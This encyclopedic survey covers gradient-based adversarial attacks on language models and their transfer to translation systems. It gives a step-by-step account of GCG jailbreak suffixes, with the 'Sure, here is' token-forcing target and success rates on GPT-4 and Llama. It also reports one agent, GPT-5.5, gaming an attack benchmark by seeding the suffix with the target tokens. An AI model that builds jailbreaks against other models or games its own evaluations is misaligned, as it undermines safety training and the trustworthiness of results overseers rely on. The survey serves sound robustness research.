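# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on language models and their transfer to translation systems

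## What is edited, what is optimised and what counts as transfer

A gradient-based adversarial attack on a language model is an automatic search for a small change to a text that makes the model err or give an output the attacker chose in advance. The change, called an adversarial edit, may be a swapped word, a misspelling or an adversarial suffix, which is a string of tokens added after the text. Researchers have used such searches against translation systems, programs that grade translations, chat models and classifiers, which sort texts into categories. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), drew wide attention in 2023 because it produced jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chat model give output its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection, in which a model treats input data as instructions, is a related problem that need not involve gradients.

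An edit found on one model sometimes works on another whose internals the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. Without transfer, an attacker would need a copy of the target model to attack it in this way.

### Tokens, losses and gradients

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Tokenizers differ from model to model. When Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, ran about half a million English words through the tokenizer of XLM-RoBERTa, a widely used multilingual model, only about 10,000 came out as a single token. A search that swaps tokens freely will therefore often produce fragments that are not words.

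The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a long list of numbers. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else, gives the same embedding. Writing the lookup as a multiplication makes the model's first step differentiable, so there is a gradient to follow.

The attacker expresses the aim as a loss, a single number that the search is meant to minimise. The loss for an attack on a translation system might be low when the system gives a high probability to a particular wrong word. For an attack on a program that grades texts, the loss can be the grade itself.

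Training a model also uses gradients, but there the text stays fixed and the weights change. An attack holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. If $T$ is the matrix of one-hot vectors, with one row per position in the text, the entry

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_{i,v}}$$

indicates how the loss $L$ would respond to putting token $v$ at position $i$. Strictly, the estimate for a swap is this entry minus the entry for the token already there, but that second term is the same for every candidate at the position and leaves their ranking alone. For a sentence of 15 tokens and the roughly 25,000 English tokens that Kalikman and colleagues allow in one variant of their method, a single backward pass gives about 380,000 such estimates. They are only linear approximations. Replacing one token with another is a jump, and the true loss after the jump may be quite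 different.

All this requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute with them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, had only black-box access to the online translators of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned a translation but no probabilities. They collected translations from each service, trained a model to imitate it, and computed gradients on the imitation. The surrogate model is the one on which the attacker runs the search, and the victim model is the one on which the attacker tries the finished edit. Much of the literature calls the victim the "target model", but in translation "target" already means the language being translated into.

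### Three types of model

A language model of the kind behind chatbots predicts the next token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, describes such a model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ for every possible next token. To produce a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the negative logarithm of that product is a natural loss for an attacker who wants that reply. The model becomes an LLM translator when a user asks it to translate or a developer fine-tunes it to do so. The request to translate and the sentence to be translated are in the same sequence of tokens.

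A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a network trained specifically to translate, and it usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the whole source sentence into a set of vectors. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already produced. NLLB-200-3.3B, a multilingual system from Meta, is an example. Like a chat model, the decoder predicts the next token, so the loss is similar, but the attacker edits only the encoder's input.

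Scorers return a number. They include language models that developers use as judges, programs that estimate translation quality, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a typical design, in which a multilingual encoder turns each text into one vector per token, a pooling layer merges these into one vector per text, and a small network maps the result to a score. Sentinel-src, which Kalikman and colleagues attack, takes only the source sentence and predicts how good its translation will be. It gives "Good morning!" 0.46 and a sentence about an eccentric aristocrat 0.34, where lower means harder to translate.

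Two common measures of translation quality are BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and reports the overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET, described in Rei, Stewart and colleagues' *COMET* (2020), is a neural network trained to predict human quality judgements from the source, the translation and a reference. Some later relatives, such as xCOMET, can also score a translation without a reference, which is called quality estimation. An attacker can optimise against COMET as well as measure with it, whereas BLEU is based on counts and gives no useful gradient.

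### Transfer, universality and ensembles

An edit transfers if it was optimised on a surrogate model and also works on a victim model that took no part in the optimisation. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer only over edited inputs on which the surrogate errs, and the victim must err on them too. The earlier formula in Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) counts every input on which the edit changes the victim's prediction, whether or not the surrogate erred. This difference hardly mattered in their experiments on images of handwritten digits, because they tuned the attacks until the surrogate misclassified nearly all the images. Attacks on text often fool the surrogate on far fewer inputs, and then the two definitions give different numbers.

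An edit is universal if it works on many different texts, whether or not it works on more than one model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searches for such an edit by minimising the average loss over a set of texts instead of the loss on one. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 requests on the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried it on 100 new requests to the same model, where it worked on 84%. This result shows high universality but doesn't measure transfer, because the suffix was tested on the model it was optimised on.

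The literature uses "universal" and "transfer" inconsistently. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) uses "universal" for a suffix that works across models, which is transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-model transfer" for a suffix that was optimised on one prompt and works on other prompts to the same model, which is closer to universality. It also reports that a suffix may fail on the prompt it was optimised on and succeed on others.

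In ensemble optimisation, the attacker adds up the losses from several surrogate models and looks for one edit that lowers the sum. The attacker hopes this will favour edits that exploit something the models share over edits that exploit a quirk of one model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the method for transfer attacks, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that it helps with image classifiers. With text, gradients over tokens are easy to add up only if the models share a vocabulary, which is why Meade and colleagues could not combine the Gemma and Starling models with Llama 2. Success on a model in the ensemble does not count as transfer, because the attacker used that model to find the edit.

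Victim models also vary in how similar they are to the surrogate. Transfer can be within a model series, such as from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion one, or between series from different developers. Transfer within a series ought to be easier, but Meade and colleagues did not find it reliably even between those two Llama 2 models. Whether two models belong to the same series is only a rough guide to how alike they are. Vicuna and ChatGPT come from different developers, but, as Zou and colleagues point out, Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs.

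Transfer between model types is more surprising. Papernot and colleagues expected transfer "so long as both models were trained to perform the same task", but a scorer and a translator are trained for different tasks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists transfer between models with different tasks as a separate category, with examples from vision. In the study by Kalikman and colleagues, the surrogate, Sentinel-src, is a scorer that doesn't translate, while the victims are an NMT system and several LLM translators. An attack succeeds on the surrogate if it lowers the score, and on a victim if it makes the translation worse. Measuring success on the victims with Sentinel-src would have been circular, so the experimenters used xCOMET, a second automatic metric called MetricX, and human raters.

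### How the count changes the figure

Suppose an attacker optimises 100 edits, one for each of 100 texts. Of these, 80 succeed on the surrogate, and 12 of those 80 also succeed on the victim. The transfer rate is 15% as a share of the successes on the surrogate and 12% as a share of all attempts. I think both figures are valid. The 15% is the better measure of how far the two models share weaknesses, and it is also the success rate for an attacker who first discards the edits that failed on the surrogate. The 12% is the success rate of the whole procedure, provided that none of the other 20 edits works on the victim.

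Both counts are in use, sometimes in the same paper. Gu and colleagues divide by successes on the surrogate in their formula for the "fooling rate", but their glossary defines the term as the percentage of images that the victim misclassifies.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Wallace, Stern and Song took 200 English sentences and tried to change one word in each German translation to its antonym. The last column below is the product of their two published figures.

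| Victim | Success on the surrogate | Transfer, share of those successes | Transfer, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |

Systran looks the most vulnerable by one count and Google by the other, but they differ by only three or four sentences out of 200, too few to rank the two systems on either count.

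Some studies leave out inputs that the victim got wrong before anyone edited them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does so to separate the failures an attack causes from errors the detector makes anyway. If the victim in the example above had already mistranslated 5 of the 80 texts, and all 5 were among the 12 apparent successes, 7 of 75 would remain, or about 9%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows how much an exclusion can change a result. It measures how often two surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights agree on which edited images transfer. Agreement looked high when the count included images that fooled no victim, but without those images it dropped to 27%, and to 14% for attacks that aimed at a particular wrong answer.

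A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because almost any disturbance will break some outputs. If random edits of equal size break the victim on 4 of the 80 texts, that is 5%, and only 10 of the 15 percentage points are due to the optimisation. Wallace, Stern and Song ran a check of this kind on Systran. After they appended an optimised phrase of seven tokens, the new translations had a BLEU score of 5.46 against Systran's own earlier translations, which means almost nothing of the earlier translations remained. Two random strings of seven tokens left the score at 62.2 and 58.8, so the further drop to 5.46 was clearly due to the optimisation.

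In Kalikman and colleagues' appendix, replacing tokens at random lowered NLLB's xCOMET scores more than the optimised edits did in all five languages. For English to Czech, the average score was 0.89 on the original sentences, 0.73 after the stronger of the two optimised methods and 0.66 after random replacement. The results were much closer with Gemini-3-Flash. The optimised edits had to keep the sentence fluent, while random words are hard to translate because they make little sense. To isolate the effect of the optimisation, a comparison would have to match the random edits to the optimised ones in both size and fluency.

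Studies of chat models more often use the unedited request as the baseline. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of Zou and colleagues' 388 test requests without a suffix and 34.5% with the better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna, so the suffix accounts for at most 26.5 percentage points. Meade and colleagues report such differences directly but set negative values to zero, which hides any case where a suffix makes a model refuse more often. Neither calculation compares the optimised suffix with a random one of the same length. Zou and colleagues also report 46.9% for GPT-4, counting a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes works. They call this an "ensemble", meaning several tries at the victim model, whereas ensemble optimisation uses several surrogate models. A fair baseline for the 46.9% figure would be the same number of tries with random suffixes.

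An attack's success is harder to measure for translation than for classification, because a translation is seldom simply right or wrong. A study must either set a threshold for failure or report an average change in quality. Kalikman and colleagues report that average xCOMET fell from 0.93 to 0.82 under their stronger method, but the average alone does not show whether every translation became slightly worse or a few became much worse while the rest stayed the same. Gu and colleagues describe a measure from Liang and colleagues (2021) that suits such graded outputs better. It divides the change that the surrogate's edit causes in the victim's output by the change that an edit optimised on the victim itself would cause. A value near 1 means that the two edits have almost the same effect. Computing the measure requires white-box access to the victim, so it cannot be used on the commercial systems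 where transfer matters most.

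## How gradients guide edits to text

Attacks on image classifiers can follow a gradient directly. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51, so the attacker subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from every pixel, computes the gradient again and repeats. Tokens have no in-between values. The attacker can compute the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, but a small step along it produces a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary.

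A toy model with two-dimensional embeddings illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the current token at position $i$ has the embedding $e_i = (1, 0)$, the loss is 3.0, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is $(0.5, -1)$. The vocabulary has three other tokens, A at $(0, 1)$, B at $(1, 2)$ and C at $(2, 0)$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the embedding to $(0.95, 0.1)$. The current token is still the closest to that point, so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A step size of 1 moves the embedding to $(0.5, 1)$, which is closest to A, but the gradient describes the loss only near $(1, 0)$ and may be a poor guide that far away. In their work on universal triggers, Wallace and colleagues tried a projected form of gradient descent and found that it converged more slowly than the method described next.

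### Scoring every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided the rounding problem by scoring all possible replacements in advance and then making one whole swap. The score comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope around the present embedding:

$$L(e') \approx L(e_i) + (e' - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

The predicted change in loss from replacing $e_i$ with $e'$ is therefore $(e' - e_i) \cdot \nabla L$. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same quantity with one-hot vectors. They represented a flip from character $a$ to character $b$ as a vector with $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$, so the derivative of the loss along that vector is the gradient entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$. HotFlip needs both entries because it compares flips at different positions. The embedding and one-hot forms agree because, by the chain rule,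 the one-hot gradient entry for a token $v$ equals $e_v \cdot \nabla L$.

For candidate A in the toy model, the jump is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$, and its dot product with $(0.5, -1)$ is $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. The table gives the same calculation for the other two candidates. Its last column lists assumed values for the model's loss after each swap.

| Candidate | Jump | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Loss when the model runs |
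|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| B | (0, 2) | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| C | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

B has the best prediction, but swapping it in raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1. A is the right choice. The estimate for A was also too optimistic, though it had the right sign, and the estimate for C, the shortest jump, was nearly correct. The predicted change grows in proportion to the length of the jump, so a distant token can rank first just because it is distant, even if the loss starts to rise partway there.

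An attacker who relies only on the estimate picks B, but one who runs the model on the two candidates with the best estimates finds A after two forward passes. Most later methods test a shortlist in this way. They can still miss the best token, because a token with a low true loss may have a poor estimate and never be tested. A longer list reduces that risk but takes more computation.

HotFlip itself skipped the test. It attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time, and it worked in the opposite direction from the toy example. The attacker picks the flip with the largest predicted *increase* in the loss for the correct label, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate this increase for every character at every position, whereas trying out each flip would take about 14,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters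 and an alphabet of 70.

To make several flips in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising edited texts at each step (ten in their experiments). The search recomputes the gradient at each of these texts. It ranks texts by the sum of the estimates for their flips rather than by measured losses, so an error like the one with B can go unnoticed. The search can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a series of flips because every later character in the word moves by one place.

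This worked well for character edits. The search could change up to 10% of the characters in a news item, and it fooled a four-topic classifier on more than 90% of items, even when the classifier had to assign the wrong topic a confidence of 0.9 for the attack to count as a success. When the required confidence was 0.5, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

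Whole words were harder to swap, because a new word can change the meaning of the sentence and so the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps made a film-review classifier misclassify only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had originally classified correctly. The success of this kind of attack depends heavily on which swaps the attacker allows.

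### From estimates to tested shortlists

Wallace and colleagues extended the estimate to universal triggers, which are phrases that have to work on many texts. They start with a neutral phrase, such as "the the the", and put it in front of every text in a batch. They choose a wrong label, compute the loss for that label and average the gradient over the batch. A low loss now means that the model is close to the wrong label, so they look for the tokens with the most *negative* predicted change in loss. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token, which is less computation than a single forward pass.

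They then add a step that HotFlip lacked, a beam search that chooses between versions of the phrase by their actual loss on the batch. The search goes through the phrase from left to right, trying the top candidates from the gradient ranking at each position.

A three-word trigger lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The search selects words only by how much they lower the loss, so Wallace and colleagues had to ban words that express a sentiment. Otherwise, the search could return an obvious word like "amazing" to make negative reviews look positive, which would reveal no weakness in the model.

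*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search to find out what a language model had learned before fine-tuning, rather than to attack it. The models it studied fill in blanks in text. To test such a model on sentiment, the method adds a few extra words and a blank to a film review, then checks whether the model tends to fill the blank with positive words when the review is positive. The search looks for the extra words that make the correct answers most probable.

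AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It computes the gradient on a batch of training examples, shortlists the top $k$ tokens for that position (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), runs the model with each of them on a second batch and keeps the best. The second batch guards against choosing words that suit only the examples used to compute the gradient. RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, reached 91.4% accuracy on film reviews with the optimised words and 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues had written by hand. The optimised words looked like nonsense, as adversarial triggers do. Searching freely over tokens produces unreadable text as a by-product, so such text is not in itself a sign that the search has found a flaw.

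### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt with a different loss. Zou and colleagues append a suffix to a request and try to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase. For the request "Write a poem about autumn", the phrase would be "Sure, here is a poem about autumn". The loss is the negative log-probability of that phrase:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

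Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input with the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the phrase, which has $H$ tokens. If the model gives the tokens in a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, the phrase has a probability of 0.09 and the loss is about 2.4. Researchers now call this a token-forcing loss.

Zou and colleagues chose a target phrase that begins with "Sure" and repeats the request. It relies on the model continuing as it began, which they describe as switching the model into a kind of "mode". They also considered using a complete answer as the target, but that would limit the search to one wording when many would do, and the resulting suffix would suit only one request. They considered "Sure" alone as well, but a suffix could make that word likely by replacing the request with one for a joke.

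With their settings, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 tokens, for example 20 exclamation marks.
2. Run the model forward and backward once. This gives a gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. Together the lists contain 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and insert a random token from that position's shortlist.
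5. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
6. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

The method is called "greedy" because each round takes the best swap it tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. A full run needs 256,000 forward passes but only 500 backward passes, so nearly all the computation goes into testing swaps. Step 4 picks swaps at random from the shortlists and tests only about a tenth of the 5,120, so a swap's rank within its shortlist no longer matters. The published algorithm also keeps the best of the 512 copies even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's. In the toy model, a batch containing only B and C would move the search to B, with a loss of 3.1. Accepting a higher loss can help if the search has reached a suffix that no single swap improves.

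GCG differs from AutoPrompt in step 4. AutoPrompt fixes one position in advance and uses all its forward passes there, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 forward passes per round and tested whether they could make a model output an exact string. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. This is probably because at many positions no single swap helps, so AutoPrompt makes no progress in rounds when it picks one of them. The gap was much smaller on the easier task of getting any compliant reply to a single request, where GCG reached 99% on Vicuna and AutoPrompt 95%.

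To produce a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses and gradients over several requests, after scaling each gradient to the same length so that no single request dominates. They add a new request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gradual approach gave better results than optimising over all the requests from the start. The loop does not depend on the opening phrase, so a researcher can replace the phrase with any differentiable loss, such as the score a program gives to a translation.

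### Why the shortlist has to be long

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that GCG needs hundreds of tests per round because the gradient is a poor estimate of a swap's effect. If the estimate were exact, a shortlist of one would be enough. They compare this problem with transfer, where an attacker uses a surrogate model's gradient against a different victim. The gradient is only roughly right in that case, as it is when an attacker uses the gradient at one token to predict the loss at another. Research on images had already found ways to make surrogate gradients more useful, and Li and colleagues tried two of them on GCG.

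The simpler one concerns how a gradient travels back through the model. Most current language models consist of a long series of blocks. Each block passes its input on unchanged, along what engineers call a skip connection, and adds the output of a module, which is either an attention layer or a small feed-forward network. If $z_m$ is the input of block $m$ and $R_m$ its module, then $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$, and the gradient has two parts:

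$$\nabla_{z_m} L = \nabla_{z_{m+1}} L + \gamma \, \nabla_{z_m} R_m(z_m) \, \nabla_{z_{m+1}} L$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the true gradient. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ in every block, so a backward path through three modules has one eighth of its normal weight, while the direct path along the skip connections keeps its full weight.

They tested this on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted how often the model's output matched the target phrase exactly. The match rate rose from 54% with ordinary GCG to 72%. Halving the skip connection's share instead reduced it to 0%. Adding the other technique borrowed from image attacks, which steers the vectors in a middle layer along a direction found by an earlier run, raised the match rate to 87%.

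With $\gamma = 0.5$, the result is no longer the gradient of the loss. It is a worse guide to very small changes but apparently a better guide to the large jumps that token swaps make. Li and colleagues offer two observations to explain this. In most blocks, the two parts of the gradient point in partly opposite directions, so they weaken each other. Also, replacing the skip connection's contents with those from a slightly altered prompt changed the loss far more than doing the same to a module's output. This second observation is weaker support than it may seem, because the skip connection carries the token itself plus everything that all earlier blocks have added, while a module's output is only one addition. Replacing the skip connection's contents would therefore be expected to change the loss more anyway.

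The experiment also shows that reducing the token-forcing loss does not always achieve the attacker's aim. Ordinary GCG made the model produce the exact phrase for 54 of the 100 requests, but an automatic judge counted only 38 attacks as successful. So in at least 16 cases, the model began with the phrase but did not do what the request asked.

### Relaxing tokens into mixtures

Another group of methods uses ordinary gradient descent but replaces the single token at each position with a mixture of tokens. A mixture gives every token in the vocabulary a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. In the toy model, a mixture of half A and half B has the embedding $(0.5, 1.5)$. Gradient descent works again because weights can change by small amounts, such as 0.01, and it can update all the positions in the same step.

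The attacker must eventually replace the mixture with a real token, because a user can type only real tokens. The mixture of A and B might have a loss of 1.0, but the attacker must choose either A, with a loss of 2.2, or B, with a loss of 3.1. Mathematicians call the problem of optimizing over mixtures a relaxation of the original problem. It is easier to solve, but its solution may not solve the original.

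Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, proposed the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). It searches for a probability distribution over texts. A matrix $\Theta$ holds one adjustable number for each token at each position, and a softmax turns every row into probabilities. Drawing a token from these probabilities is a sudden choice through which no gradient can pass, so during the search GBDA replaces the draw with a smooth imitation, the Gumbel-softmax:

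$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T)}$$

The random noise terms $g$ supply the randomness of the draw. The temperature $T$ sets how close the result is to a single token. At a high temperature the weights are nearly equal, and as $T$ approaches 0 almost all the weight goes to one token.

This form makes it easy to add goals besides causing an error. Guo and colleagues add a term for fluency, measured by the probability a language model assigns to the text, and a term for similarity to the original, measured by comparing the two texts' internal vectors in a model. Both terms are differentiable, so the search can balance them against the main loss, whereas HotFlip could use such conditions only to accept or reject a swap. When the optimisation ends, GBDA draws real texts from the distribution and tries them one by one until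 the model errs. It needs several tries because a low relaxed loss does not guarantee that every sampled text works, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

GBDA worked very well on classifiers, reducing the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model, from 95.1% to 2.5% at classifying news by topic. But in Zou and colleagues' comparison, it never produced an exact target string on either chat model. Changing a classifier's answer only requires one of a few labels to overtake another, while forcing an exact string requires getting every token right, so small errors from rounding do more damage.

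Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, attributed part of the problem to the distribution over tokens. At a low temperature each *sample* is close to a real token, but nothing makes the underlying probabilities concentrate on one token. A position can stay evenly split between tokens A and B throughout the search, so the final draw picks between them at random.

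Their alternative drops the noise and adjusts the weights directly. After a gradient step, the weights in a row may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so the method replaces them with the nearest valid set. Suppose three tokens have the weights $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and a gradient step changes them to $(0.9, 0.4, -0.1)$. The projection subtracts 0.15 from each weight and sets any negative result to zero, which gives $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. Removing tokens this way, as happened to the third one, makes it easier to convert the weights back to real tokens. A second projection controls how widely the weight is spread. In one example, the two projections left about 10 possible tokens per position out of some 65,000.

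After every step, the method also takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting real text, and keeps the best text so far. The attacker has therefore measured the true loss of the final suffix. Geisler and colleagues still found that many steps could pass without improving the real text, and conclude that working prompts made of real tokens are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

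*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) applies exponentiated gradient descent to chat models. Instead of subtracting from each weight, as the projected method does, this method multiplies it by $\exp(-\eta g)$, where $g$ is the weight's gradient entry and $\eta$ is the step size. It then divides each weight by the row's total so that the weights add up to 1 again. A step of the same size as before turns $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ into about $(0.61, 0.27, 0.12)$. No weight can become negative, so none has to be cut off, but no weight reaches zero either. To compensate, Biswas and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the mixture and its rounded version. They also add a term that favours spread-out weights. This second term opposes the first, so the balance between them needs tuning.

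Biswas and colleagues also prove that the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided that the loss is smooth and the steps are small. The theorem is of limited use because it concerns the relaxed loss and does not guarantee anything about the text after rounding. It also does not cover models with certain common activation functions, or the variant with the Adam optimiser, which they added to make the method more stable. Their case for the method therefore depends on experiments. On five open models, they report higher success rates than three earlier attacks, along with some transfer to other models.

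The speed of the relaxed methods is easier to establish. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, Geisler and colleagues' projected method ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG ran 0.3, because each GCG step tests hundreds of candidates. After 60 seconds per prompt, the projected method had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The projected method's times are averages over 25 prompts run in parallel, and the method was tuned on half of the benchmark's prompts. Zou and colleagues had measured a much lower success rate for GBDA, 4% to 6%, in an earlier test on Vicuna. The two tests used different prompts, and Geisler and colleagues also tried 256 configurations of GBDA. Such tuning can change results a great deal.

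### The methods at equal compute

Comparisons by a method's inventors are hard to trust because each team chooses its own task, hardware and settings. *Claudini* (2026) provides a broader comparison, though it mainly tested whether AI agents could design better attacks. It gave coding agents 33 earlier methods and their results, and asked them to write a new method, test it and keep improving it without human help. It compared the old and new methods by running them under the same conditions.

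In the comparison, each attack had to make the model output ten randomly chosen tokens using only a 15-token suffix as input. Random targets have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the loss reflects how well the method searches. Every attack had a budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this allows roughly 600 rounds of GCG with 512 candidates each, or more than 70,000 steps of a relaxed method that computes one gradient and tests one rounded suffix per step. The table shows the average loss over five models and the loss on two of them, where lower is better.

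| Method | Five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' version 82 | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |
| GCG with halved module gradients | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.41 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.44 | 7.12 | 3.54 |
| Universal triggers | 8.23 | 12.01 | 8.12 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 |

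The formula in *Claudini* sums the loss over the ten target tokens, but judging by their size, the reported figures seem to be averages per token. Guessing uniformly among about 150,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12 per token, roughly that of the weakest methods on Qwen. If so, GCG's loss of 4.43 means a target token typically had a probability of about 1%, and the agents' 1.85 means about 16%. Forcing a model to produce arbitrary text is evidently much harder than forcing a phrase like "Sure, here is", which a chat model often produces anyway.

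GCG and projected gradient descent reached about the same loss. Geisler and colleagues measured a speed advantage for projected gradient descent that did not produce a lower loss here, but the two tests differ in too many ways (targets, models, tuning, clock time versus arithmetic operations) for either to refute the other. AutoPrompt did much worse than GCG, which agrees with what Zou and colleagues found on exact strings. The results also support the modified gradient of Li and colleagues, which reached a lower loss than plain GCG on four of the five models. Their other technique, which steers a middle layer, did worse than plain GCG on average when used on its own.

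Tuning matters about as much as the choice of algorithm. An automatic search over GCG's settings lowered its average from 4.43 to 3.26, matching the best method run with its own published settings. Many of the variants proposed since 2023 were compared with an untuned GCG, so part of their reported improvement may come from better settings.

The agents mostly recombined what was in the library. Version 82, written by Claude Opus 4.6, starts from ADC, a relaxed method that begins with mixtures and gradually sharpens them, and adds a mild form of the gradient scaling that Li and colleagues developed for token swaps. Another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same idea independently. The few new elements were ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random after a number of steps without progress. The agents did much worse without the library, where Opus 4.6 reached a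 loss of 2.12 on the Qwen targets it was optimising for, against 0.12 with the library.

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 started the search from a suffix that already contained the target tokens. The loss fell to 0.04 on new targets, but the method was no better at searching, and the experimenters left it out of the main comparison.

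The agents' advantage is uneven. On Qwen, the first of the three models they worked with, version 82 did far better than everything else. On Llama-2-7B, which they also worked with, it did slightly worse than plain GCG and clearly worse than tuned GCG. On Llama-3-8B, which they had not used, its loss was 0.77, compared with 3.55 for GCG. The average of 1.85 hides these differences, and results also vary widely between individual targets.

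The ranking also leaves out much of what some methods were built to do. To compare the search procedures alone, the experimenters removed fluency terms, special weights for the first word of the reply and other parts designed for jailbreaks. GBDA's place near the bottom is therefore consistent with its success in producing fluent edits that fool classifiers. The comparison gives no average for exponentiated gradient descent. The closest figure is for an agent's variant with repeated restarts, which reached a loss of 3.6 on the Qwen training targets, compared with 3.8 for the strongest earlier method. On models with safety training, the agents' methods also succeeded more often than the earlier ones.

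## Attacks on machine translation systems

An edit to the source sentence counts as a successful attack on a translation system only if it damages the translation more than it changes the source's meaning. A correct translation often changes when the source does. If an attacker replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday" and the German translation changes from "Montag" to "Dienstag", the system has made no mistake.

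Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this condition into a formula. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $\hat{x}$ the edited one and $y$ a reference translation of $x$. The system translates $x$ as $y_M$ and $\hat{x}$ as $\hat{y}_M$. A similarity score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The relative loss in the translation is

$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}$$

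or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if

$$s(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt} > 1$$

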